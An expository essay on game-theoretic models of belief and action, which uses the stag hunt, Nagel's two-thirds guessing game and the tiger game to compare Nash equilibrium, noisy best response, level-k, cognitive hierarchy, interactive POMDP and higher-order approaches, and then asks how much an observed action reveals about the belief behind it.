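# Beliefs and Actions in Game-Theoretic Models of People

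## What do beliefs and actions mean in game theory?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do. Chess is the usual example, but elections, wage bargaining and arms races have the same structure. Some theorists use game theory to work out what a rational person ought to do, and others use it to predict what actual people will do. Such a prediction normally includes both what a person believes the others will do and what the person then does. Many models of people don't separate belief from action as everyday speech does. A modeller may give a player no belief beyond a forecast of the opponent's move, infer a player's belief from their move, or hold that believing something is the same as acting in a certain way.

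### A game with two hunters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game by three parts: the players, the actions open to each player, and a function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. This number, the player's payoff, represents how much the player values the outcome, so it need not be money. In the simplest kind of game, players choose simultaneously, which means that each chooses without knowing the others' choices, even if they act at different times.

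The stag hunt is a game of this kind. In Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, and then a hare runs past one of them. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives payoffs for a version with two hunters, here called Ann and Bob. A hunter who goes for the stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, because nobody can bring down a deer alone. A hunter who goes for the hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

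| | Bob: Stag | Bob: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann: Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* has a stag hunt with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3 and 0. The hunters rank the outcomes the same way in both versions, but a hare is worth half as much as a share of the deer in the first and three quarters as much in the second. This difference should matter to a hunter who is unsure whether her partner will hunt the deer.

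### Beliefs and best responses

In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over what the other players will do. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) calls this a conjecture. With one opponent and two actions, a single number describes the whole distribution, such as the probability p that Ann assigns to Bob going for the stag. If Carol joined the hunt, Ann would need a probability for each of the four combinations of Bob's and Carol's choices, and she might well think that they would stay or desert together.

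Ann's expected payoff from an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by her belief:

- Stag: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p
- Hare: 3 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3

A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given a belief. So Stag is a best response only if 4p is at least 3, which means p is at least 0.75. At 0.75 both actions are best responses, and below it only Hare is.

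That is a fairly demanding level of trust. Skyrms points out that a pessimist will hunt hare, and so will a merely cautious player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, since at p = 0.5 hunting stag has an expected payoff of only 2. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold would drop to 0.5, and the cautious player could choose either.

A best response can turn out badly. If Ann's p is 0.9 and Bob chases the hare, she gets nothing. She was still rational as Aumann and Brandenburger define the term, because a rational player maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

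Ann's belief p is distinct from facts about the world that can take the same value. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, considers a large population in which the more successful strategy spreads. If more than 75 percent of the population hunts stag, the stag hunters take over; if less than 75 percent does, the hare hunters take over. The arithmetic is the same as Ann's, but here the 75 percent is a share of a population, and nobody in it needs to have an opinion about that share. Ann could live in a population where 90 percent of people hunt stag and still hold p = 0.5.

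The payoffs in the stag hunt do not determine the belief p, so anyone who wants to predict behaviour must get it from another source. Skyrms observes that for hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change her belief about the other, and that game theory based on rational choice does not explain how or why that change might happen.

Ann's belief about what Bob will do can come from a second-order belief, which is a belief about what another player believes. Suppose Ann is 80 percent sure that Bob puts a probability of 0.9 on her choosing Stag, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he puts it at only 0.5. If she also assumes that he best responds, she expects him to choose Stag in the first case and Hare in the second. Her own p, the probability she puts on Bob choosing Stag, is therefore 0.8, which gives her an expected payoff of 3.2 from Stag, compared with 3 from Hare. She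 needs the assumption that Bob best responds to get from her second-order belief to p, because without it she could know exactly what he believes and still have no idea what he will do.

John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, described it as "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do" (quoted in Goeree and García-Pola, 2023, *S Equilibrium*).

### Nash equilibrium, with and without beliefs

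Game theory developed around the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in terms of choices alone. It is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to what the others actually do. The stag hunt has two equilibria of this kind, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, either would have done better by switching.

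Goeree and García-Pola remark that beliefs played no role in Nash's concept of equilibrium, but other theorists include them. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) divides Nash equilibrium into three principles: players have expectations about one another, they respond optimally to those expectations, and the expectations are accurate. However, players can reach an equilibrium even when their expectations are inaccurate. Suppose Ann and Bob each believe there is a 0.5 probability that the other will hunt stag. Both hunt hare, which is an equilibrium, although neither predicted what the other would do.

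Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players would have to know to guarantee a Nash equilibrium. The simplest answer is that each player is rational and knows both her own payoffs and what the others will do. In that case, they note, players' conjectures, meaning their beliefs about what others will do, match the others' actions. They also prove a less obvious result for two players, which doesn't require either to know the other's action. If both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

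The stag hunt has an equilibrium that can be read as describing either the hunters' actions or their conjectures about each other. If each hunter goes for the stag with probability 0.75, both actions have an expected payoff of 3, so neither hunter gains by changing. On the traditional reading, Ann and Bob each choose at random, as if throwing a four-sided die and hunting hare if it lands on one particular side. The reading that Aumann and Brandenburger adopt uses the same equation, but Ann makes a definite choice, and 0.75 is the probability Bob assigns to her hunting stag.

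### Noisy best response

Best response is an all-or-nothing rule. Ann always hunts the stag at p = 0.76 and never does at p = 0.74. People make mistakes, so theorists who fit models to data often use a noisy best response, in which people choose better actions more often, but not always. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to experiments in which psychologists asked people to compare the intensity of two lights or two sounds. The answers tracked the difference, with some randomness when it was small.

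The logit rule is the version that game theorists now commonly use. For the stag hunt it is

P(Stag) = e^(λ × 4p) / (e^(λ × 4p) + e^(λ × 3))

where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) gives the two extremes. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows without limit the rule approaches best response.

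Take p = 0.7 and λ = 1. Stag then has an expected payoff of 2.8 and Hare has 3. Since e^2.8 is about 16.4 and e^3 is about 20.1, the chance of Stag is 16.4 / 36.5, or about 45 percent. A strict best responder with this belief would never hunt the stag. Ann does so almost half the time, because the mistake costs her only 0.2. The same calculation at other values gives the following:

| Ann's p | Expected payoff of Stag | Best response | Chance of Stag at λ = 1 | Chance of Stag at λ = 10 |
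|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Hare | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | Hare | 45% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | either | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | Stag | 55% | 88% |
| 1 | 4.0 | Stag | 73% | over 99.99% |

An older rule, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, divides the payoff of an action by the sum of the payoffs, which at p = 0.7 makes the chance of Stag 2.8 / 5.8, or 48 percent. Goeree and colleagues note that this rule does not work when payoffs are negative, and that adding the same constant to every payoff changes its probabilities even though the strategic situation stays the same. The logit rule has neither problem because it depends only on the difference between the payoffs. It does depend on their scale. If every payoff is doubled, a player with λ = 1 behaves as a player with λ = 2 did before.

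The worked example contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The 70 percent is Ann's belief about Bob, while the 45 percent is the modeller's belief about Ann, who may feel no doubt as she sets off to hunt the stag.

The logit rule does not determine p. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose noisily but their beliefs must match the resulting choice probabilities. Ann's belief of 0.7 does not meet this condition, because if Bob is like her, he hunts the stag only 45 percent of the time. Correcting her belief to 0.45 lowers her own chance of choosing Stag to 23 percent, and correcting it again to 0.23 lowers that chance to 11 percent. Further corrections converge to about 6 percent, the only value at λ = 1 where belief and behaviour agree. Goeree and García-Pola therefore describe quantal response equilibrium,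 like Nash equilibrium, as a model of choices and not of beliefs. In the experiments behind *M Equilibrium* (2018), however, beliefs generally differed from person to person and from the choices people made.

### Three ways to merge a belief with an action

A man driving to work sees a car waiting at a side road and assumes it will stay there. Suppose a modeller describes his state of mind using only this prediction. The model then leaves out any small chance that the other driver will pull out and any thought about what she may have noticed. It sets his belief equal to a predicted action. In the stag hunt, this means that p can only be 0 or 1 if the predicted action is definite. Level-k models, in which each player best responds to the predicted action of a slightly less strategic player, have this form.

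We can also reason in the other direction and infer a belief from an action. When a woman leaves home with an umbrella, her neighbour concludes that she expects rain. He assumes that she wants to stay dry and that she chooses sensibly. But she might just be returning the umbrella to a friend. Similarly, someone who sees Ann go for the stag and knows her payoffs can conclude that her p was at least 0.75, provided that she best responds. If she chooses noisily, that conclusion is unsafe, because at λ = 1 she still goes for the stag 45 percent of the time when her p is 0.7.

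When a man drops into a chair without looking, most people would say he believed it would hold him, though no thought about the chair crossed his mind. On one account, his belief consists in things like sitting down without checking, and no further inner state causes the sitting. This account treats an action as a belief. A theorist can also make the reverse claim, that acting consists in predicting that one will act.

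These claims are about different things: what a belief contains, what an observer can find out about it, and what believing is. Any of them can hold or fail without the others. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will hunt the stag, so her belief is just a predicted action, but she chooses by the logit rule with λ = 1. She will hunt hare 27 percent of the time, and an observer who then infers that she distrusted Bob will be wrong. Suppose instead that she believes Bob will hunt the stag with probability p = 0.8, and she best responds without error. An observer who sees her hunt the stag can correctly infer that p is at least 0.75, but her belief is not a predicted action, because it includes a 20 percent chance that Bob will hunt hare.

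Neither case settles whether Ann's belief is anything more than her readiness to act. Her choice could be perfect evidence of a belief that is still a separate state of her mind, just as smoke can be excellent evidence of a separate thing, fire. A philosopher who thinks that believing consists in acting can still deny that a single act reveals much. On this view, holding p = 0.8 might amount to a pattern of choices across many possible hunts, some with fat hares and some with thin ones, and Ann has gone on only one of them.

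## How do recursive models set a belief equal to a predicted action?

In a recursive model of the stag hunt, the theorist calculates Ann's belief p by assuming some simple behaviour for Bob, then working out the best response to it, the best response to that response, and so on for a few steps. Ann's belief about Bob is the action calculated one step before her own.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern described this kind of reasoning in 1928, in a passage about Sherlock Holmes that *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) quotes at length. Holmes is on a train to Dover and expects his enemy Moriarty to overtake him and catch him there, so he gets off at a station on the way. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to that station. Holmes would then have foreseen that and stayed on the train, and Moriarty would have reacted differently again.

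### The level-k recursion

A level-k model stops this regress by giving each player a level, k, which is the number of steps the player takes. The calculation starts from the anchor, an assumption about how an unstrategic opponent behaves:

- Level-1 belief: the opponent behaves as the anchor describes.
- Level-1 action: the best response to that belief.
- Level-k belief, for k of 2 or more: the opponent is certain to play the level-(k−1) action.
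- Level-k action: the best response to that belief.

Suppose a level-0 Moriarty heads for Dover. A level-1 Holmes gets off at the station, a level-2 Moriarty waits for him there, and a level-3 Holmes stays on the train because he is certain that Moriarty is at the station. A level-5 Holmes is certain that Moriarty is in Dover. Holmes is certain of Moriarty's location at every level.

In the stag hunt, the usual anchor is a hunter who chooses at random, so a level-1 Ann has p = 0.5 and hunts hare. A level-2 Ann is certain that Bob will hunt hare, so her p is 0 and she also hunts hare, as do players at every higher level. If the anchor instead hunted stag 80 percent of the time, a level-1 Ann would hunt stag, and p would be 1 from level 2 upwards. Only a level-1 player can be uncertain here, because her p is the anchor's probability of hunting stag.

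Once the theorist has fixed the anchor and the payoffs, she chooses a whole number, k, and the belief follows from it, so the belief adds no free parameter to the model. Without the recursion, she would have to choose a value of p between 0 and 1 for each hunter. The choice of k also determines what a player believes about the opponent's beliefs. A level-3 player, for example, takes her opponent to be a level-2 player who takes her to be a level-1 player.

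Schipper and Zhou say that they do not know how these steps relate to what happens in a human brain, and that "level-k best response" would be a better name.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard illustration is the guessing game in Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins the prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

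With an anchor of 50, a level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2. A level-3 player expects 22.2 and guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player expects the others to guess 50 × (2/3)^(k − 1) and guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

These figures ignore the player's own effect on the average, which is small in a large group. Nagel used groups of 15 to 18 people. In a group of 15, a level-1 player who allowed for her own guess would choose about 32.6 instead of 33.3. In a group of three, she would choose about 28.6. Nagel found no sign that her subjects tried to make this correction.

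Nagel introduces the levels as orders of belief. A player with first-order beliefs thinks about what the others will do, a player with second-order beliefs thinks about the others' first-order beliefs, and so on. But her model defines a player as "strategic of degree n" if he chooses the number 50 × (2/3)^n, whatever he believes. For degree 2 that number is about 22, so the definition fits someone who picks 22 because it is her house number as well as someone who has worked through two steps.

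The same people played four rounds and saw the average after each one. For the later rounds, Nagel considered replacing the anchor of 50 with the previous round's average. The first-round average across her two-thirds groups was 36.7. From there, a level-1 player would guess 24.5 and a level-2 player 16.3. Changing the anchor changes all the beliefs in the model, even though each player's level stays the same.

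### Mixtures of lower levels

A level-3 player in this game is convinced that everyone else is at level 2. That is an odd thing to be convinced of, since she could presumably imagine people who think less than that. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player best respond to a mixture of all the levels below her own. They assume that the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level k is

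f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the average level. They chose this distribution because each further step of thinking puts more strain on working memory, so the share of players at level k, relative to the share at level k − 1, should fall as k rises. With τ = 1.5, which they suggest as a reasonable value for many games, about 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent at level 1, 25 percent at level 2 and 13 percent at level 3.

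A player in this model knows the relative shares of the levels below hers and ignores everyone else. A level-2 player therefore divides 0.223 and 0.335 by their sum, 0.558, and gets weights of 0.4 for level 0 and 0.6 for level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Level | Average expected in level-k | Guess in level-k | Average expected in cognitive hierarchy | Guess in cognitive hierarchy |
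|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 34.3 | 22.8 |

As players take more steps of reasoning, the level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, but the cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3 because even players who take many steps still believe that some of the others guess at random.

Camerer and colleagues see an advantage in the cognitive hierarchy model because its players' beliefs about the population become more accurate as they think harder, while beliefs in a level-k model become less accurate. With τ = 1.5, a level-4 player in a level-k model is certain that everyone else is at level 3, but only about one person in eight is. They report, however, that the two models fit the data about equally well.

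A player in a cognitive hierarchy still doesn't consider that others may be thinking as hard as she is. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. They also tried a version in which players recognise others at their own level. A player's beliefs about her own level must then match that level's choices, so the theorist has to solve for an equilibrium at every level. That version fitted their data worse.

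This model partly separates belief from action, since a level-2 player no longer treats a single action as certain. But her belief is still a list of predicted actions with weights, and the theorist sets those weights for the whole population by choosing τ, so no player can have her own opinion about how clever the others are.

In the stag hunt, the richer belief may not change the action. A level-2 Ann in the cognitive hierarchy gives weight 0.4 to a Bob who chooses at random and 0.6 to a Bob who hunts hare, so her p is 0.2, compared with 0 in the level-k model. She hunts hare in both models. If she instead chose by the logit rule with λ = 1, she would hunt stag 10 percent of the time at p = 0.2 and 5 percent at p = 0.

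### Who is the level-0 player?

In most level-k models, the theorist assumes that nobody is actually at level 0, even though the anchor looks like a description of somebody's behaviour. Schipper and Zhou conclude that level-0 players are "just beliefs of level-1 players". Their version of the model replaces the level-0 player with a first-level belief, which can be any probability distribution over the opponent's actions.

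I think the rewriting is more than tidying up, because how we read the anchor can change what a level-1 player should choose. Nagel offers two readings of the number 50 in her game. It could be the average of many random guesses, or it could be a number that stands out because it is in the middle. In a large group, both readings lead a level-1 player to choose 33.3. With only two players, they lead to different choices, because the lower of two different numbers is always closer to two-thirds of their average. A level-1 player who expects a random guess should then choose 0, the only number that is sure not to lose. If she is certain that her opponent will say 50, any number below 50 wins.

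Cognitive hierarchy models differ because they assume that level-0 players exist. These players make up 22 percent of the population when τ is 1.5, and a level-2 player is right to take them into account. Camerer and colleagues also include them for a statistical reason. If a model gives zero probability to something that even one subject did, the likelihood of the whole data set is zero, however well the model predicts everyone else. Including players who choose at random gives every action a positive probability.

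In Schipper and Zhou's reading of the level-k model, a belief can be set equal to a predicted action only from level 2 up. The model explains a level-2 player's belief, which is the prediction of what a level-1 player will do, but it assumes the level-1 player's belief without explaining why anyone would hold it.

### Beliefs about what the other player believes

In a level-k model, Ann's opinion about Bob's beliefs matters only through the single action it leads her to predict. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) represents more of that opinion. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of someone who makes a series of decisions without being able to see the state of the world. The decision-maker holds a probability distribution over possible states and revises it after each observation.

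Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door has a payoff of −100, and opening the prize door has a payoff of 10. Listening for a growl has a payoff of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. A player who starts at 50 percent and hears a growl from the left becomes 85 percent sure that the tiger is on the left, and a second growl from the left makes her 97 percent sure. If she considers only her next payoff, she should listen until she is 90 percent sure, because opening the other door then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening.

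The two-player version adds Bob, who hears the tiger's growls separately from Ann. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, and everything Ann has heard up to then no longer helps her locate it. She therefore needs to know whether Bob has opened a door, and the only direct sign is a creak, which she hears with 90 percent accuracy. To judge this more accurately, she has to consider what Bob believes about the tiger.

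Bob will listen now whether his belief is at 50 percent or 85 percent. After one more growl from the left, he will keep listening if he was at 50 percent but open the right-hand door if he was at 85 percent. If Ann's belief about Bob consisted only of the predicted action "listen", she could not tell these cases apart and would have no warning that the tiger was about to move.

In the interactive POMDP, Ann's belief is therefore a probability distribution over combinations of a state of the world and a model of Bob. A model of Bob can include his own belief, along with his payoffs and what he is able to observe. After each move, Ann updates it roughly as follows:

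1. For each model of Bob that she considers possible, she works out what he would have done.
2. She works out how his action and hers would have changed the world.
3. She considers what Bob might have observed, and updates the belief inside her model of him.
4. She gives more weight to the combinations that make her own observation likely.

She cannot look into Bob's mind, and she cannot change it except by doing something that he might notice.

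Bob's belief can include a model of Ann, who has a model of Bob, so the nesting could go on forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it at a finite level. A level-0 player has beliefs only about the tiger and treats the other player as noise, such as a 10 percent chance each turn that a given door opens by itself. A level-1 player has beliefs about the tiger and about level-0 models of the other player, and so on. The levels build up from an unstrategic opponent, as in level-k, but each level now contains a range of possible beliefs instead of one action.

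This approach takes a lot of computation. If a player considers up to M models at each level, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand problems, each of which may be hard. The theorist also has to supply starting probabilities for all these models, so the approach lacks the simplicity of the level-k model.

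*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the level-k recursion and the Poisson mixture to games that unfold over time, and lets a player revise her estimate of the average level as she watches others play. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 1.5, which counts as much as two rounds of experience, and then sees play at levels 2, 3 and 2. Her new estimate is (2 × 1.5 + 2 + 3 + 2) / (2 + 3) = 2. If she is a level-2 player, she now gives level 0 a weight of one-third and level 1 a weight of two-thirds. She can only revise her belief about how far people think ahead, and the calculation assumes that she can tell someone's level from what they did. Zhu and colleagues left experiments to later work.

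### Beliefs about how the other player will respond

When a level-2 Ann decides what to do, she takes Bob's action as given. She assumes he has already responded to an imaginary opponent who chooses at random, so nothing she does will change his mind. This assumption can be wrong, for example if Bob knows her well or can see her plans.

*My take on higher-order game theory*, which Nisan describes as an unfinished sketch, builds a recursion for players who have accurate beliefs about each other. A player of order 0 is an action. A player of order 1 is a rule that takes a belief about the opponent's action and returns an action, possibly with some randomness. A player of order 2 takes a belief about which order-1 rule the opponent follows and returns an order-1 rule to follow. In general, each order turns a belief about opponents of the order below into a player of that lower order, until only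 actions are left.

The stag hunt shows how much this differs from level-k. A level-2 Ann hunts hare if the anchor is random. An order-2 Ann who knows that Bob will best respond to whatever she chooses can choose stag. Bob foresees this and hunts stag too, and each gets 4. Both versions of Ann have taken two steps, but the level-2 Ann predicts what Bob will do, while the order-2 Ann predicts how he would respond to each of her choices.

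In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. In one version, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. An order-3 player can commit to a probability of cooperating equal to 51 percent of her opponent's. Each percentage point he adds to his own probability then lowers his expected payoff by 0.01 directly but raises it by 0.0102 through her response, so an order-2 opponent cooperates with certainty. His expected payoff is 0.02, and hers is 1.49.

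When two players have the same order, neither can simply respond to the other, and their beliefs have to be consistent with each other. For two best responders of order 1, Nisan finds that this gives a Nash equilibrium. Diffractor's *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, an earlier post that Nisan builds on, describes what can happen without this condition. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver one level above the other can commit to going straight, and the other will swerve, but two identical drivers who both try this will crash.

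Only the belief at the bottom of this hierarchy is about an action; the others are about rules, which can prescribe a different action for every situation. Setting one of these higher-order beliefs equal to a predicted action would remove what makes the higher orders different from level-k.

### Mixed strategies as beliefs

The equilibrium approach has no anchor, because each player's belief depends on the other's. Aumann and Brandenburger interpret the two probabilities of 0.75 in the stag hunt's third equilibrium as the hunters' beliefs about each other's actions.

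Their two-player theorem assumes that both players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's beliefs. In the proof, Bob thinks that Ann might hunt either stag or hare. He knows her belief and knows that she is rational, so each action must be a best response to that belief. Both can be best responses only if her p is exactly 0.75. By the same argument from Ann's side, Bob's belief must also be 0.75.

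Other uncertain beliefs can't meet these conditions. Suppose that Ann's p is 0.6 and that Bob knows it. Then he knows that she will hunt hare, since the stag is worth only 2.4 to her. If Ann knows that he knows this, she knows that he will hunt hare too, which contradicts her belief that there is a 60 percent chance he will hunt stag.

Under the theorem, each belief matches a strategy in the equilibrium, but it may not match what the other person does. At 0.75, Ann can hunt the stag while Bob hunts the hare. Their actions are then not in equilibrium, even though their beliefs are, because Ann gets nothing and would have chosen differently if she had known Bob's choice.

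The conditions are demanding because people seldom know each other's probabilities, where knowing means being certain of the exact belief. Aumann and Brandenburger ask whether this could ever happen in a situation of economic interest, and suggest a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics about how customers bargain, and she happens to know those statistics, so she knows what he believes about her. Aumann and Brandenburger add that they don't want to make too much of this story. It also covers only half of what the theorem needs, because the salesman must know what she believes about him.

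If Carol joins the hunt, Ann and Bob may have different beliefs about what she will do, and then no single probability can represent her action. For games with three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger therefore assume that any such differences come only from different information. They also assume that the players' beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. They give examples in which the result fails if either assumption is dropped.

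### When the belief is exactly a predicted action

A level-k player needs to know much less about her opponent's mind, because the model allows her to be wrong about it. From level 2 upwards, her belief exactly equals a predicted action if the anchor is fixed, every best response is unique, and she knows the opponent's payoffs and is certain of the opponent's level.

A player's level means little if the theorist can choose the anchor after seeing the player's action. A guess of 22.2 is level 2 when the anchor is 50 and level 1 when it is 33.3. Schipper and Zhou generalize this to games with finitely many actions, proving that every rationalizable action is a level-1 action for some anchor. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the opponent's actions, where those actions must themselves be rationalizable. Schipper and Zhou conclude that experimenters must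 commit to an anchor in advance.

Ties cause a different problem. In the version of the stag hunt with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, a level-1 Bob with p = 0.5 gets an expected payoff of 1 from either action. Under Schipper and Zhou's definition, a level-2 Ann may then hold any belief about what he will do. Camerer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that players choose at random between equally good actions. This rule is what settles Ann's belief, because it keeps p at 0.5 however many steps she takes.

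Even the guessing game does not strictly pass this test. Suppose a level-2 player in a large group is certain that everyone else will guess 33.3. The target is then 22.2, and the others miss it by 11.1, so she wins the whole prize with any guess between 11.1 and 33.3, whether 22.2 or 25. A level-3 player who allowed for this could expect a target anywhere from 7.4 to 22.2. The familiar sequence of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 depends on assuming that players aim for the target itself. That would be the unique best response if the prize shrank with distance from the target.

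Ann's uncertainty about Bob's payoffs makes her uncertain about his actions. Suppose she is at level 2 in the original stag hunt, with a random anchor, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Bob values hare at only 1 and a 20 percent chance that he values it at 3. A level-1 Bob expects a payoff of 2 from stag, so he hunts stag if he values hare at 1 and hare if he values it at 3. Ann's probability p that Bob hunts stag is therefore 0.8, and she hunts stag. She can predict his action for each set of tastes, but her belief is an average of the two predictions, weighted by how likely she thinks each set of tastes is.

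Certainty about the opponent's level is hardest to maintain when players move in turn. Suppose that Bob can stay at home for a sure 3.5, and that Ann sees whether he turns up before she chooses. With a random anchor, a level-1 Bob stays at home, so a level-2 Ann is certain that he will. If he turns up anyway, then in Schipper and Zhou's version of level-k for such games, she assigns him the highest level below her own that fits what she has seen. Level 1 does not fit, so she returns to the anchor, puts p at 0.5 and hunts hare. She could instead infer that a rational Bob would give up a sure 3.5 only if he were at least 87.5 percent sure that she would join him in hunting the stag.

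## When does an action reveal the belief behind it?

When Bob gives up a sure 3.5 to join the hunt, Ann can't tell whether he is 90 percent sure that she will join or completely certain, because he would join in either case. An observer can learn from an action only that the person holds one of the beliefs to which that action is a best response. How much the observer learns depends on how large this set of beliefs is and on whether the observer knows what the person wants.

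### The range of beliefs behind an action

In the stag hunt, an observer who sees Ann hunt hare learns her p is at most 0.75, and if he sees her hunt stag, he learns it is at least 0.75. Hunting stag is more informative because it leaves a narrower range. Suppose the observer initially thought every value of p was equally likely. After seeing her hunt stag, his best estimate is 0.875, which can be off by at most 0.125. After seeing her hunt hare, it is 0.375, which can be off by as much as 0.375.

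A player's action doesn't always reveal her level. With a random anchor, every level from 1 up hunts hare, whether p is 0.5 (level 1), 0 (level 2) or 0.2 (level 2 in the cognitive hierarchy model), so we can't infer which of these beliefs she holds from seeing her hunt hare.

Some actions reveal nothing about a player's beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is a best response to every belief, so a defector could believe anything about her opponent. Cooperating is never a best response, so a player who cooperates is not simply maximising her own payoff. An observer needs a better account of what she wants before he can say anything about what she believes.

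The size of these ranges also affects how groups behave. A group of 100 hunters might have values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a hare is worth 3, then 25 of them hunt stag. If a hare is worth only 2.2, the threshold falls to 0.55 and 45 of them hunt stag, even though their beliefs are the same. A level-k model with a random anchor predicts that all 100 will hunt hare in both games.

Goeree and García-Pola found an example of this in two three-player games, where each player chose between R, B and Y. The level-k model predicts that in both games, level-1 players choose Y and higher levels choose B. The subjects' average beliefs did not differ significantly between the games, but their choices did (p < 0.001). In one game, Y was a best response to a much larger set of beliefs, and more of the subjects' beliefs fell within that set. Someone who saw only the choices might well have thought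 that the subjects expected different things in the two games. The averages don't show that each subject's beliefs stayed the same, but they show why a change in behaviour is poor evidence of a change in belief when the payoffs have changed too.

### When the observer does not know what the person wants

Up to this point the observer has known how much Ann values each outcome. In practice, he is more likely to know how much meat or money she gets. Suppose that the payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 are kilos of meat, and that the value Ann places on meat is the square root of the amount, so each extra kilo is worth less to her than the one before. Her expected values are then:

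- Stag: p × √4 = 2p
- Hare: √3, which is about 1.732

She hunts stag only if p is at least 1.732 / 2, or 0.866. If her p is 0.8, Stag is worth only 1.6 to her, so she hunts hare. An observer who assumes she values meat in proportion to its weight concludes that her p is at most 0.75. He underestimates her trust in Bob because he overlooks her caution about food.

The error can also go the other way. If Ann values meat at the square of the amount, the threshold is 9/16, or about 0.56. At p = 0.6 she hunts stag, and the same observer concludes that her p is at least 0.75. If she values x kilos at x^a, the threshold is 0.75^a, which is close to 1 when a is very small and close to 0 when a is very large. An observer who knows nothing about a can conclude from Hare only that Ann was not certain Bob would hunt stag, and from Stag only that she did not rule it out.

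Ann might also care about Bob, who goes home with nothing if he hunts stag while she hunts hare. Suppose she counts each unit of his payoff as half a unit of her own. Stag is then worth 6 to her if Bob hunts stag and 1.5 if he hunts hare, while Hare is worth 3 if he hunts stag and 4.5 if he hunts hare. The threshold falls to 0.5. At p = 0.6 she hunts stag partly out of kindness, and the observer overestimates her confidence in Bob.

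### Different beliefs that lead to the same choices

Even watching Ann for a long time may not separate her beliefs from her values. An expected value is a sum of products, each a probability times a value. If we multiply one of the probabilities by a positive number and divide all the values that go with it by the same number, the products stay the same. Every action then has the same expected value as before, so Ann's choices stay the same. The only constraint is that the new probabilities must still add up to 1.

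Suppose that Ann's p is 0.8 and she values the outcomes at 4, 3 and 0. We can halve the 0.8 and triple the remaining 0.2, which gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. We then double the values for when Bob hunts stag, and divide the values for when he hunts hare by 3. The result describes another hunter, Dora:

| | Ann | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Bob hunts stag | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value of Stag if Bob hunts stag | 4 | 8 |
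| Value of Hare if Bob hunts stag | 3 | 6 |
| Value of Stag if Bob hunts hare | 0 | 0 |
| Value of Hare if Bob hunts hare | 3 | 1 |
| Expected value of Stag | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected value of Hare | 3 | 3 |

Both of them hunt stag. Ann does so because she thinks Bob probably will. Dora thinks he probably won't, but any given catch is worth six times as much to her on the days when he does. (Perhaps she sells her meat, and the price collapses when Bob brings a hare to market.)

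Changing the payoffs doesn't distinguish Ann from Dora. If the hare grows from 3 kilos to 3.2, both become indifferent between the two options. New information doesn't distinguish them either. If they hear a rumour that is twice as likely to circulate when Bob is going after hare, Ann's p falls from 0.8 to 0.67, Dora's falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and both switch to Hare.

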